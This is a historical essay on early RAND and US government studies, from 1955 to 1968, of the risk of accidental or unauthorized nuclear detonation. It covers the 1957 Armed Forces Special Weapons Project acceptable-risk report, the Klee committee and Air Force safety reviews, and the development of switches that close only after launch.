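# Early RAND and US Government Studies of Accidental and Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation, 1955 to 1968

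## How a nuclear weapon could explode unintended, and why the question became pressing in the 1950s

Between 1955 and 1968, analysts tried to estimate how likely it was that an American nuclear weapon would explode by accident, or that someone would fire one without authority. They worked for the US Army, the Air Force, the weapons laboratories, Congress, and the RAND Corporation, a research organization then financed mainly by the Air Force. The United States has never had an accidental nuclear explosion, even a partial one, as Reese notes in *DoD nuclear mishaps*, a later report for the Defense Nuclear Agency. The analysts therefore had no cases to count and had to reason from how the weapons worked, how people handled them and how many there were.

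### From battery to explosion

A fire or a severe blow can set off ordinary explosive, but the plutonium or enriched uranium in a nuclear weapon explodes only if enough of it comes together, tightly enough, for a chain reaction to sustain itself. This is called a supercritical mass. Weapons in the 1950s usually achieved it by implosion. A shell of high explosive surrounds the nuclear core, and detonators all over the outside of the shell fire at the same instant, so that the shock wave squeezes the core evenly from every side. If the explosive goes off at only one point, the wave comes from one side and should blow the device apart without a nuclear explosion, though how reliably this would happen depended on the design.

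Electricity fires all the detonators together, and it reaches them in steps. Batteries supply the power. Arming closes the switches that let the power through. Fuzing picks the moment, for instance a set height above the target. Firing sends a high-voltage pulse to every detonator at once. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes the hardware ("S2C" is shorthand for safety, security and control). Stevens worked on weapon safety for some thirty years, most of them at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the electrical and safety parts of nuclear weapons. The batteries that Sandia began to develop in September 1954 supplied 28 volts for arming and fuzing, and 2,500 volts for charging the unit that fired the detonators. An arm/safe switch kept the batteries disconnected from everything downstream, and a small 28-volt motor moved its contacts.

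Stevens compares this arrangement with plumbing. In a conventional bomb, safety comes from a physical gap between the fuse and the explosive, like two lengths of pipe that nobody joins until water is wanted. In a nuclear weapon the pipe was already joined, so safety depended heavily on a closed valve that held back the flow.

Engineers could add more switches to the firing circuit. One type, an environmental sensing device, closes only when it senses the motion of a real launch or drop. Reese also lists pressure switches, timers, and cables that pull out as the bomb leaves the aircraft. All of these safeguards can fail if an accident reproduces the conditions of an attack. A bomb that falls out of a disintegrating bomber, as happened near Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, goes through much the same motions as one the crew drops on purpose.

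### Capsule weapons and sealed-pit weapons

Until the mid-1950s, the nuclear core of an American weapon was a separate capsule that crews put into the bomb only when preparing to strike, usually in the bomb bay after takeoff. This safeguard did not depend on switches. A weapon stored without its capsule could burn, or its high explosive could detonate and kill everyone nearby, but it could not produce a nuclear yield because the only nuclear material left inside was a little natural uranium. For this reason, a bomber that crashed near Albuquerque in 1950 with a bomb aboard posed no danger of a nuclear explosion. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) calls the separable capsule "the ultimate in nuclear detonation safety". The batteries were also kept out of the weapon. They were wet cells that needed charging beforehand and lasted less than a month once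 installed.

Keeping the nuclear capsule out of a bomb protected against an accidental nuclear explosion only until the capsule was inserted. Designers call a weapon one-point safe if detonating its explosive at a single point gives no significant nuclear yield, and the limit eventually became the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the nuclear parts, later calculated that some early bombs, once assembled, had a much higher chance of nuclear yield from such a detonation than later rules would allow. By the mid-1950s some bombs held so much nuclear material, so close to the explosive, that Los Alamos could not show them to be one-point safe, so it filled their hollow centres with inert material that was removed only after takeoff. The general aim, though, was to build one-point safety into the design.

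A sealed-pit weapon left the factory with its core permanently enclosed in its shell of explosive. The first sealed-pit warhead, the W25 for an air-defence missile, went into regular production in 1957. A new kind of battery, the thermal battery, arrived with it. A thermal battery can be stored indefinitely and is inert until an electrical pulse heats its chemicals, after which it delivers power almost at once. Engineers called the new weapons "wooden bombs" because, in principle, a soldier could store one with no more care than a piece of wood. But everything needed for a full nuclear explosion was now inside one case at all times.

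That left two ways an unintended nuclear explosion could happen. Fire or impact might set off the explosive at one point, in a weapon that was less one-point safe than its designers believed. Or current might reach the normal firing circuit and fire the detonators together, causing the nuclear explosion the weapon was designed to produce. A blocked switch was the main defence against the second, but it only made an explosion unlikely, whereas the missing capsule had made one physically impossible.

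Engineers in the 1950s had reasons to think the probability was low. They left ample space between circuits and kept critical cables apart. They also assumed that a short circuit to ground would disable the weapon, and that soldered joints would melt in a fire and break the circuit. Plummer and Greenwood, writing from Sandia forty years later, say that some of these assumptions had no technical basis. Charred insulation behaves unpredictably, and a fire can fairly easily put 28 volts across the terminals of a safety switch.

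Plummer and Greenwood trace the decision to give up the capsule to the fear of a surprise attack, which would leave no time for assembly. Stevens says the sealed design's main attraction was that it made better use of scarce nuclear material. Both explanations can be true, and military planners got a weapon that was more economical and ready at any moment.

### From storage to target

A weapon passed through many people and organizations before it was used, and an accident could happen while any of them held it. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency formed in 1946, designed and made the weapons through its laboratories and at first kept custody of them. Finished weapons went to national stockpile sites on military bases. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project (AFSWP), a joint organization of the services with its field command at Sandia Base in Albuquerque, commanded these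 sites. A junior AEC employee, technically a guest there, held the capsules. The AEC would release them to the service that was to use them only on the President's order. From late 1954, the services also had operational storage sites run by their own personnel.

After storage, a weapon went through transport, testing, loading onto an aircraft or missile, perhaps a long wait on alert, then takeoff or launch, arming, release and the fall to the target. Stevens did part of this work as an Army officer in 1952 and 1953. His battalion collected nuclear artillery warheads from storage, prepared them and handed them to the gunners. His own task at the end was to insert the capsule and replace a green SAFE plug with a red ARM plug.

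He also saw a safety precaution set off the detonators in a training warhead. During a simulated final test, a technician noticed a reading that meant battery power had arrived too early. The technician pulled out the ARM plug to make the warhead safe, but this removed a voltage that had kept part of the firing circuit from operating, and the detonators fired. The training warhead's explosive sphere was inert, but the hundreds of pounds of high explosive in a real one would have killed the crew.

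Bomb racks had a similar weakness. Safety pins locked the bomb in place, but crews removed them for takeoff and landing so that they could jettison the bomb in an emergency. With the pins out, a single fault in the rack could release the bomb. Reese attributes accidental releases at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico and at Florence, South Carolina, to racks of this kind.

Responsibility for preventing an unintended detonation was less clear than the chain of custody suggests. In January 1953 the AEC and the Defense Department signed agreements on who would develop and produce which parts of a weapon. According to Stevens, neither of the two governing documents covered safety, security or control over use. Because the capsule was kept apart from the bomb in peacetime, officials thought of safety as a wartime matter, chiefly that of protecting the bomber crew from its own bomb after release.

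### Three different events

The studies deal with three events that are easily confused. An *accidental detonation* is a nuclear explosion that nobody intended, caused by component failure, fire, impact or a handling mistake. An *unauthorized detonation* is one that somebody causes deliberately without a valid order. An *accidental war* is a war that starts because one side mistakes an accident, a false alarm or an unauthorized act for an attack. Such a war needs no prior explosion, since a false alarm could be enough. An accidental detonation could also kill many people without starting a war, provided that leaders on both sides understood what had happened.

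Accidents and deliberate misuse call for different methods of study and different defences. An engineer can test a switch ten thousand times and estimate how often it fails, but no such test can estimate how often a disaffected airman would misuse a weapon. Stevens holds that deliberate misuse cannot meaningfully be given a probability and can only be examined through scenarios of who might try what. An open switch stops stray current but does little against a trained man who knows how to close it. The capsule system had also offered some protection against misuse, because anyone attempting it first had to get the core from its AEC custodian. The sealed pit removed that obstacle, and the coded locks of the 1960s were one attempt to replace it.

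Official accident counts use yet another definition, which covers nuclear explosions, unauthorized launches, burning weapons, radioactive contamination, lost or stolen weapons and any public hazard. Plummer and Greenwood put the number of American accidents under this definition at 32 between 1950 and 1980.

### More weapons and less warning

While the design was changing, the number of weapons rose steeply. The yearly totals below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The alert figures come from the official history of alert operations by Strategic Air Command (SAC) (1991), the Air Force command that operated the long-range nuclear bombers and missiles. Aircraft on "ground alert" were bombers with weapons loaded and crews ready for immediate takeoff, and the tankers that refuelled them.

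| Year | US nuclear weapons | Share of SAC bombers and tankers on ground alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 2,422 | none |
| 1957 | 5,543 | 11% (alert began 1 October) |
| 1958 | 7,345 | 12% |
| 1959 | 12,298 | 20% |
| 1960 | 18,638 | one-third |
| 1961 | 22,229 | one-half (from July) |

The US nuclear stockpile kept growing until it peaked at 31,255 weapons in 1967, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021).

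Growth on this scale made even a small risk per weapon matter more. Suppose, for illustration, that each weapon had a one-in-a-million chance of exploding accidentally in a given year. The chance of an explosion somewhere that year would be about one in 413 with the 1955 stockpile and about one in 45 with the 1961 stockpile. If anything, this calculation overstates the risk in 1955, since most weapons then were of the capsule type and could not have exploded in storage. It also leaves out alert, which moved weapons from bunkers to loaded aircraft. In a test of airborne alert from March to June 1959, one SAC bomber wing kept five B-52s in the air around the clock.

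The services had serious reasons for keeping their forces this ready. By the mid-1950s the Soviet Union had thermonuclear weapons, a growing long-range bomber force and ballistic missiles in development. SAC's planners reasoned that an opponent with the weaker force would rely on surprise, and that bombers caught on the ground could not retaliate. They saw readiness as a way to prevent nuclear war, arguing that the Soviet leadership would hesitate to attack if it expected a good part of SAC to be airborne within minutes.

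Three weeks after the alert began, General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, sent a top-secret letter to the Air Force chief of staff (Strategic Air Command, 1957). He had 129 bombers standing by with 138 weapons. The first overseas aircraft could take off in thirty minutes, but he might wait two hours for a decision to use the weapons, and he had no authority to use them himself "regardless of the situation". He wanted one-third of the force able to take off within fifteen minutes and a response to attack that was "essentially automatic". He wrote that the restrictions then under discussion would "make scapegoats of the operational commanders in the event of a modern Pearl Harbor". Power was advocating for more aircraft and more freedom to act, but his letter shows how a commander could regard an extra check on a weapon as a danger.

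### Never without an order, always with one

A nuclear weapon must fire whenever a valid order comes and at no other time. Every case in the later studies concerns the difficulty of meeting both requirements.

Requirements for reliability came before requirements for safety. When there was material for only a few bombs, Los Alamos wanted fewer than one in 50,000 to fall short of full yield. In the early 1950s, with more material on the way, a joint civilian and military committee relaxed the target to one failure in a hundred. Designers had pursued reliability by duplicating components, so that one could fail and the weapon would still work. Safety calls for the opposite arrangement, in which the failure of any one component prevents detonation.

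A switch might close by mistake once in a thousand times and fail to close when wanted once in a thousand times. If two such switches fail independently and are wired in series, so that current must pass through both, an accidental path forms only once in a million times, but the weapon is a dud about twice in a thousand. Wiring them in parallel, so that either can complete the circuit, reduces duds to one in a million but raises the rate of accidental paths to about two in a thousand. Designers can combine the two layouts to get some of each benefit, but this takes more space and adds weight and complexity. A fire that engulfs both switches makes independent failure doubtful, so the one-in-a-million figure may not hold.

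Designers also worked under schedule pressure. Stevens tells of a Sandia engineer in the 1950s, Delfred Olson, whose high-voltage arm/safe switch had a persistent fault that threatened a delivery date. Olson raised the problem with Robert Poole, the vice president for development, who made clear that the date could not slip. Stevens took this to mean that management would accept some loss of safety to keep the schedule. Olson and his colleagues repaired the switch in time.

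## The acceptable-risk studies of 1955 and 1957: natural disasters as the measure

An engineer who cannot rule out an accidental nuclear explosion has to decide how unlikely it must be. In the 1950s the services usually set a limit in the military characteristics, a document that told the AEC's laboratories what each new weapon had to do. The limit applied to the *premature probability*, the services' term for the chance that a weapon explodes before anyone means it to. In 1957 an analyst at the AFSWP's field command compared the military characteristics that the services had proposed or approved between January 1956 and March 1957. The limits were inconsistent. The limit for one warhead in storage was 1 in 100,000 and for another 1 in 1,000,000, with no reason given for the difference. Most of the limits covered only the random failure of components and left out human error. One also excluded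 fire, which had a separate limit.

The analyst then tried to work out a consistent set of limits. The resulting study, the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons*, is dated 1 October 1957 and carries a notice that the commander had not approved its conclusions. The command issued it "only for the exchange and stimulation of ideas".

### Two studies, one of them missing

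The analyst had searched the literature for a logical basis for such limits and found a single study. The Army's Office of Special Weapons Development, at Fort Bliss in Texas, had issued it on 1 June 1955 under the title *Acceptable Military Risks from Accidental Detonation of Atomic Weapons*. No public copy seems to exist. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained the 1957 report through a Freedom of Information request for his book *Command and Control* (2013), but not the Army study. Martin Hellman, a Stanford University researcher who studies the risk that nuclear deterrence will fail, asked readers for a copy in a post for the Federation of American Scientists. Outsiders know the Army's method only from the few paragraphs about it in the 1957 report.

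Hellman calls the 1957 document a Sandia report in his post and in the title of his longer analysis, where he also gives it the name of the Army study. The mistake is easy to make because the field command that produced the document was next to the Sandia laboratory, but the command worked for the armed services that would store and use the weapons. Two years later, the head of Sandia was among those who objected to numerical limits of this kind.

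### From floods to kilotons

The Army analysts began with the major catastrophes in the United States over the previous fifty years. They assigned each one an equivalent nuclear yield based on deaths, property damage, or both, and drew a curve showing how often disasters of each size had happened. The nation had survived disasters at this rate, so they inferred that it could survive accidental nuclear explosions at a similar rate.

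The studies proposed wartime limits that roughly matched the actual rate of disasters, and peacetime limits of about a tenth of that rate. Each limit covers all the weapons in a yield class combined and assumes that an accident sets off one weapon at full yield. The peacetime figures below come from Martin Hellman's transcription of the 1957 document in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*.

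| Yield of the weapon | Acceptable accidents per year in peacetime | Equivalent to one accident in |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 megatons | 0.00001 | 100,000 years |
| 1 to 10 megatons | 0.00005 | 20,000 years |
| 100 kilotons to 1 megaton | 0.0003 | about 3,300 years |
| 10 to 100 kilotons | 0.002 | 500 years |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | 0.008 | 125 years |
| 0.1 to 1 kiloton | 0.05 | 20 years |

Multiplying these limits by ten gives a rough idea of the disaster record behind them. Over fifty years, that record would have included about 25 events in the smallest class, four in the next and one in the class from 10 to 100 kilotons, but the expected number in the larger classes is well below one. A fifty-year record is most unlikely to include an event that happens once in ten thousand years. The limits for hydrogen bombs, the most destructive weapons, therefore had the weakest support, since the Army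 analysts must have extended the curve beyond their data to set them.

The 1957 analyst called the Army's figures debatable but knew of none more comprehensive. The analyst also reported one of the Army's conclusions, that safety criteria should normally be strict and that anyone who wanted to relax them should first demonstrate the advantage.

### The limit for one weapon

A designer works on one weapon and cannot do much with a limit for the whole country. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project analyst therefore converted the yearly limits into a limit per weapon:

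*p* = (*A* × *L*) / *N*

Here *A* is the acceptable number of accidents per year for that class of yield, *L* is the number of years a weapon spends in the stockpile, and *N* is the number of such weapons. The result, *p*, is the highest acceptable chance that one weapon will explode by accident during its stockpile life. The analyst assumed an average life of ten years and a stockpile for 1960 to 1965. Censors removed the assumed numbers of weapons before releasing the document.

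Suppose, for illustration, that the stockpile held 10,000 weapons of 1 to 10 kilotons. The limit for each over ten years would be 0.008 × 10 / 10,000, or 0.000008 (1 in 125,000). With 500 weapons above 10 megatons, the limit for each would be 0.00001 × 10 / 500, or 1 in 5 million. If the number of weapons doubles, the limit for each must be halved to keep the national risk the same.

The analyst then calculated the chance of having no accident at all under these limits, and called it the "assurance". The calculation uses the Poisson distribution, which describes rare, independent events. If accidents occur at an average rate of *A* per year, the chance of none in *T* years is *e* raised to the power −*AT*. For weapons of 1 to 10 kilotons over ten years, *AT* is 0.08 and the chance of no accident is 0.923, which the 1957 document gives as 0.92.

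| Yield | Chance of no accident in ten years, recalculated | Figure in the 1957 document |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 megatons | 0.9999 | 0.99 |
| 1 to 10 megatons | 0.9995 | 0.99 |
| 100 kilotons to 1 megaton | 0.997 | 0.99 |
| 10 to 100 kilotons | 0.980 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | 0.923 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 to 1 kiloton | 0.607 | 0.60 |

Hellman worked this out with a colleague, Richard Duda, who realized that the table must cover ten years. They did not need the censored stockpile numbers, because the number of weapons, *N*, cancels out. The formula divides the national limit by *N* to get the limit for each weapon, and adding up the risk over all the weapons multiplies it by *N* again. Ten years is the assumed life of a weapon, but Hellman could not see why the analyst had chosen it and considered it far too short. His objection still has some force, since the risk continues as new weapons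 replace old ones, and over forty years the 0.92 falls to 0.73.

The table also lists a separate limit for each class. The six yearly limits add up to 0.06 accidents a year, so the chance of going ten years without an accident of any size would be about 0.55. Nearly all of this risk comes from the smallest weapons.

The analyst judged 0.92 satisfactory and 0.60 too low. The disaster curve does not support this distinction, since both figures follow from it equally. By this point the analyst was also applying a personal sense of what odds would be tolerable, and this overrode the curve. The analyst tightened the limit to 1 in 100,000 per weapon for weapons below 1 kiloton and considered a single limit of 1 in 10 million acceptable for everything larger.

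### Weapons ready for use

Sandia regularly estimated the chance that random component failures would set off a given weapon. Its estimates were extremely small for sealed-pit weapons in storage. They were much larger for weapons outside storage, and in most cases they exceeded the limits that the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project analyst had just derived.

The analyst wrote that designing the weapons to meet the limits appeared mandatory if safety was the primary criterion. But this would reduce reliability, and at the extreme it could leave the services with a weapon they could not use. The analyst doubted that they would accept any further loss of reliability, and argued that a country that wanted to be able to retaliate had to accept some risk. So for weapons in "operational storage", meaning ready for use, the analyst adopted the Army's wartime limits, which were about ten times looser,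 and applied them in peacetime.

This was an odd use of the wartime figures, which were now to be applied to bombers and missiles waiting on American bases in peacetime. The analyst had already questioned whether a wartime limit should rest on disaster statistics, since enemy action in a full-scale war would do far more damage than any accident.

The analyst also assumed that only a tenth of the stockpile would be ready at any time. The permitted risk was then divided among fewer weapons, so the limit for each could be looser by another factor of ten. Together the two changes made the limit for a ready weapon about a hundred times looser than the formula's limit for a stored weapon. The next table shows the effect on the chance of no accident in ten years.

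| Yield | At ten times the peacetime rate | After the analyst's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 megatons | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 to 10 megatons | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 100 kilotons to 1 megaton | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 10 to 100 kilotons | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 to 1 kiloton | 0.00 | 0.95 |

The Poisson formula gives nearly the same results for the middle column. An average of half an accident a year in the smallest class means five in ten years, and the chance of having none in that time is below 1 in 100. The analyst found the two lowest figures unacceptable and replaced the calculated limits with round numbers, 1 in 50,000 per weapon above 10 kilotons and 1 in 10,000 per weapon below. Even with these limits, the chance of no accident with a ready weapon of any size is only about three in four over ten years. This figure is not in the document because the analyst did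 not combine the classes. It assumes that every weapon was exactly as dangerous as the limits allowed, so it reflects the highest permitted risk, not the weapons' actual risk.

The corrected figures also make it possible to work out part of the censored stockpile. At odds of 1 in 10,000 per weapon, an assurance of 0.78 implies about 2,500 ready weapons of 1 to 10 kilotons, and therefore about 25,000 in all. An assurance of 0.95 implies a total of about 5,000 weapons below 1 kiloton. The analyst was evidently expecting about 30,000 small battlefield weapons, nearly as many as the entire US stockpile at its peak in 1967. For 25,000 weapons of 1 to 10 kilotons, the disaster curve would have allowed a risk of about 3 in a million per stored weapon, about thirty times the recommended limit of 1 in 10 million.

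The calculation for ready weapons assumed that one-tenth of weapons would be ready. The analyst warned that new operating concepts could invalidate it by putting many more weapons in a ready state. SAC's ground alert began on the document's date, and its growth over the next four years was the kind of change the analyst had warned about.

### Human error and the recommended limits

The analyst listed four ways a full-scale accident could begin: random component failure, accidents in storage and handling, human error, and sabotage. Component failure was the easiest to estimate because engineers could test the parts. Storage accidents were harder to estimate but, in the analyst's view, the easiest to design against. For example, a thermal fuse would melt and break the circuit at a lower temperature than the thermal battery needed to activate, so a fire should disable the weapon before the battery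 could supply power. The analyst proposed screening personnel carefully to guard against sabotage.

Human error was the largest unknown. "Based on current limited knowledge of human error and educated guesses", the analyst assumed it was ten times as likely as component failure to cause an accidental detonation. According to an appendix, there was too little information to state probabilities for human error even semi-quantitatively. If the guess was right, the limits in most military characteristics covered perhaps a tenth of the danger, because they counted only component failure. The analyst therefore recommended setting the limit for all causes first and giving component failure a tenth of it.

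The main recommendation was to design weapons so that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion from all causes, including sabotage, would be less than 1 in 10 million per weapon over its stockpile life, from storage to target. If meeting this goal would make a weapon militarily unusable, the limits below would apply instead.

| Condition of the weapon | Yield | Limit per weapon life, all causes | Limit for component failure alone |
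|---|---|---|---|
| In storage, including transport and maintenance | Above 1 kiloton | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| In storage, including transport and maintenance | Below 1 kiloton | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Ready, including loaded on an aircraft or launcher | Above 10 kilotons | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Ready, including loaded on an aircraft or launcher | Below 10 kilotons | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

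The limits for ready weapons also applied to a missile flying over friendly troops or populations. Once a bomber crew had begun the drop sequence, the limit became 1 in 1,000 for as long as the explosion could endanger the aircraft. Military characteristics for bombs already included this figure.

The permitted risk for a 5-kiloton weapon was a thousand times as high on a loaded aircraft as in storage. The fallback clause also left the decision to whoever judged that a safer weapon would be unusable. The analyst had already said how the services were likely to judge this.

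A complete weapon system has three parts, any of which can contribute to an accident: the warhead, the "adaption kit" that connects it to a missile or aircraft, and the carrier itself. The appendix nevertheless allots the warhead alone the whole tenth of the overall limit assigned to component failure. If the other two parts were equally prone to fail, component failure would account for three-tenths of the limit. The analyst saw this but thought it unimportant because all the numbers were so uncertain.

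The practical advice was mostly about human error. The services should examine each complete system for possible mistakes, design equipment to make them less likely, remove unnecessary tests and handling, and enforce the remaining procedures. This advice did not depend on the disaster curve and would have been sensible at almost any estimate of the odds.

### How many deaths the top limit implies

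Hellman tried to work out where the Army's figures came from. He assumed that the Army would accept an accidental explosion if its expected toll, meaning the deaths it would cause multiplied by its yearly probability, equalled the number of Americans who die in natural disasters in a year. He put that number at about 500. Dividing 500 by 0.00001, the limit for explosions above 10 megatons, gives 50 million deaths from one such explosion, roughly a third of the American population at the time. Even 250 disaster deaths a year would give 25 million. Hellman called 50 million "seemingly a ridiculously high figure" and wondered whether the Army had assumed the worst case or had been careless.

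Part of the answer is in the 1957 document. The peacetime limits are about a tenth of the disaster rate, so the wartime limits should be compared with the 500 deaths a year. This reduces the implied toll from 50 million to 5 million.

Five million is still too high, because Hellman's 500 deaths come from disasters of every size, including lightning strikes. The Army curve matched each class of explosion only with disasters of similar size, so the largest bombs should account for only part of the yearly toll. Suppose the San Francisco earthquake and fire of 1906, which killed about 3,000 people, was the only event in fifty years in the class from 10 to 100 kilotons. An explosion a thousand times more powerful devastates about a hundred times the area, which would mean about 300,000 deaths. The Army study might have used a quite different method, but its limits do not require tens of millions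 of deaths.

Hellman inferred the expected-deaths rule. He acknowledges in his analysis that the 1957 document never states it, but his post for the Federation of American Scientists presents it as a requirement of the report. The Army also counted property damage, which a calculation based only on deaths leaves out.

Hellman saw a second sign of careless work in the spacing of the limits. If damage grows with the area destroyed, a tenfold increase in yield should lower the acceptable rate by a factor of about 4.6, but the Army's limits fall by factors of between 4 and 6.7. This mismatch is weak evidence of error, because a curve drawn through actual disasters need not follow the scaling law for blast areas exactly.

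He reconstructed the rule so that he could apply it to terrorism and nuclear war, though he said he did not necessarily accept it. The rule would permit a yearly risk of at most 1 in 200 for a terrorist attack that killed 100,000 Americans, and 1 in 200,000 for a nuclear war that killed 100 million. Most people he asked thought the real risk of such a war was far higher. Applying the Army's tenfold margin for peacetime as well would have made both limits ten times stricter.

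### Whether a number could serve at all

The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project analyst doubted that the public would react to a nuclear accident as it did to a natural disaster. People treated natural disasters as tragic but unavoidable. After a nuclear accident they would probably blame the "irresponsible" military and scientists, and the political pressure could restrict the weapons programme. The Army's conversion of disasters into kilotons did not account for this reaction, or for the possibility, also on the analyst's list of consequences, that an accident might lead to war. Both omissions make the limits too generous, and the analyst did not try to correct for either.

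Sandia returned to the question of public acceptance in 1969 and 1970. Stevens set up a group to find out how much risk of scattered plutonium the public might accept so that a weapon could destroy itself in an accident or when someone tampered with it. The group concluded that any such goal would be too demanding for any practical design to meet. Deliberate misuse was especially hard to handle, and the work stopped.

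Acceptable limits are also easy to mistake for forecasts. A review of Schlosser's book in The Independent reported that American experts in 1957 had put the chance of an accidental hydrogen bomb explosion at one in five per decade. The nearest match in the 1957 document is the assurance of 0.82 for ready weapons of 10 to 100 kilotons, which leaves a chance of a little under one in five. If that is the source, the figure was the risk that a proposed limit would allow, and the recommended limits cut it to about one in fifty. RAND took up the question of how likely an accident actually was in 1958.

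The heads of the weapons laboratories objected to numerical limits in general on more practical grounds. Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961) reproduces a letter that Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos, Edward Teller of Livermore and Julius Molnar of Sandia sent to the AEC in June 1959. They wrote that safety requirements had grown from one paragraph for an early intercontinental missile warhead to sixteen subparagraphs for a new anti-submarine weapon. Designers aimed for weapons that would work 995 times in 1,000, but knew they could never afford enough tests to prove that a weapon had reached that goal. It therefore seemed "senseless" to the laboratory heads to make the reliability figure a requirement, and they applied the same argument to numerical limits for safety.

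About 600 tests without a failure are enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon works at least 995 times in 1,000. By the same method, it would take about 30 million weapon lifetimes without an accidental explosion to show that the chance of one is less than 1 in 10 million per lifetime. Analysts therefore have to calculate a probability that small, and the calculation rests on the doubtful assumption that parts fail independently.

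The laboratory heads proposed keeping a numerical design goal for system malfunctions, which designers would check with the best calculations available. For human error and unauthorized procedures, they asked for "all practical measures" instead of a number. The official limits of 1968 were again firm numbers per warhead, and they too covered only component malfunctions.

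## The safety reviews by weapons engineers and Air Force officers, 1957 to 1961

While one analyst in Albuquerque worked out how small the risk should be, others there reviewed the new sealed-pit weapons one design at a time, looking for specific ways each could go off. These reviews began early in 1957, and by mid-1960 the Defense Department required one for every nuclear weapon system. Much of what outsiders know about them comes from Stevens, who briefed one of the first review groups, coordinated a large retrofit and completed one of Sandia's two reports on the subject. He wrote his history about forty years later and told every argument from Sandia's side. The 1961 Sandia report, now public, confirms parts of his account and corrects others.

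### The Klee committee

Donald Quarles prompted the reviews. He had been president of Sandia until the summer of 1953, when the capsule bomb was still the standard design. When he visited Sandia Base early in 1957 as Secretary of the Air Force, the engineers briefed him on the new sealed-pit weapons. According to Stevens, Quarles was reportedly worried about the W25, the warhead of the Genie air-defence missile, because fighter aircraft carrying the Genie would fly over the United States with a complete nuclear weapon.

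On 8 February 1957 AFSWP's field command set up a board of military officers under a Navy captain, William Klee. Klee was reportedly about to retire, which may have made it easier for him to give unwelcome advice. The board examined 14 sealed-pit projects then in development and reported on 25 March. It made 18 recommendations, some of which called for fundamental changes to Sandia's designs.

Some people at Sandia called the committee's work "nit-picking" and "incredible what-iffing". Sandia's management still spent a year working on the problem with Los Alamos and Livermore, and its president, James McRae, sent the AEC chairman four reports on what the laboratories would fix. Donald Cotter, a Sandia supervisor who had unofficially advised the committee, was also assigned to answer it. He knew the designs well, but he had helped produce some of them.

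Stevens sees the same weakness in how Sandia handled safety before 1957. In 1955 the leaders of its weapon projects worked out a philosophy of electrical safety without anyone independent of the projects. Cotter wanted two arm/safe switches in a bomb, while another project leader, Lee Hollingsworth, thought one was enough. Neither gave way, so both designs went into the stockpile, and the difference mattered in the Goldsboro crash of 1961.

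Deadlines also discouraged late changes. Robert Poole would not let the repair of a faulty safety switch delay a weapon, because Sandia as a whole treated the AEC's delivery dates as absolute. Those dates followed from a stockpile memorandum that the President personally approved each year. Stevens knew of no case in which Sandia had missed one.

### The Air Force study group and its standard warning

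Within two months of the Klee report, the Air Force had created what Stevens calls the nation's first dedicated nuclear safety organization, based at Kirtland Air Force Base, next to Sandia. The officers who carried out its studies came from the commands that flew, moved and maintained the weapons, including SAC, and from AFSWP's field command. This group, later known as the Nuclear Weapon System Safety Study Group, issued 13 reports in its first year and had completed about 70 studies or reviews by June 1960.

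The Air Force group reviewed weapon designs, as the Klee committee had, but also the aircraft or missile, the ground equipment, the crew and the written procedures. In Sandia Corporation's account of the 1961 routine, the designers explained the components and brought the hardware when possible. The command that would operate the weapon presented its plan for every stage from storage to target. The group then looked for weaknesses and, if the system was close to entering service, visited a unit to see the equipment and procedures. Members who disagreed could file a minority report. Once Air Force headquarters approved a recommendation, the responsible agency had to carry it out.

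One early member, Lieutenant Colonel John Rawlings, argued that hardware alone could never make nuclear weapons safe enough, and that the discipline of the people handling them had to count as part of the system. Delfred Olson, the Sandia engineer who sat with the group, credited him with the idea of "positive measures", which later became the official standard. Stevens, relying on Olson's recollections, considers this thinking crucial to the two-person rule and to the Human Reliability Program, the screening and monitoring of people who handle nuclear weapons.

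SAC's first alert bombers carried older capsule bombs, with the capsules already on board in a mechanism that could insert them in flight. Stevens says that nobody told the AEC about this, and that the study group considered only the newer sealed-pit bombs until the older ones developed reliability problems. According to the Sandia Corporation report, many older weapons were still in use in 1961 and were less safe than modern ones when on alert, because their main protection was keeping parts separate, which was then not fully possible.

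In January 1958 Stevens, eight months into his job, briefed the group on a warhead for the first long-range missiles. Sandia had decided that the warhead needed no arm/safe switch. It was supposed to be inert without two separate signals, which the missile would send only after launch.

The officers were not satisfied with Sandia's argument, which assumed that only a missile in flight would supply the signals. Their secretary, Major Floyd Trogdon, added a paragraph warning that a person with enough technical knowledge, some equipment and a little time could supply them deliberately and set the warhead off at full yield. Stevens describes the paragraph as boilerplate, since it applied to every warhead the group had examined. The group relied on fences and guards to prevent such an act, concluding that "the physical security system is the primary deterrent".

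### A switch that waits for the launch

Robert Peurifoy, who supervised the warhead's electrical design, objected at once to depending on guards. He had Stevens fit the missile warhead with a pair of switches that Sandia was developing for a bomb. The engineers came to call such switches environmental sensing devices.

The device is a switch inside the warhead, in the path of the arming signals. It stays open in storage, in transport and on the launcher, so a signal sent by mistake goes no further. After launch, the missile's sustained acceleration moves a part in the switch that closes the contacts, and from then on the missile's signals can get through. In the model that Sandia later adopted for most of the stockpile, the moving part was a piston that had to push air past itself as it travelled. It therefore responded to sustained acceleration but not to the violent, brief shock of a knock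 or a fall from a loading trolley.

John Foster, a director of the Livermore laboratory, once watched a technician at a military site test a warhead's connector with an ordinary electrical meter, apparently without authorization. The device was meant to stop this kind of mistake.

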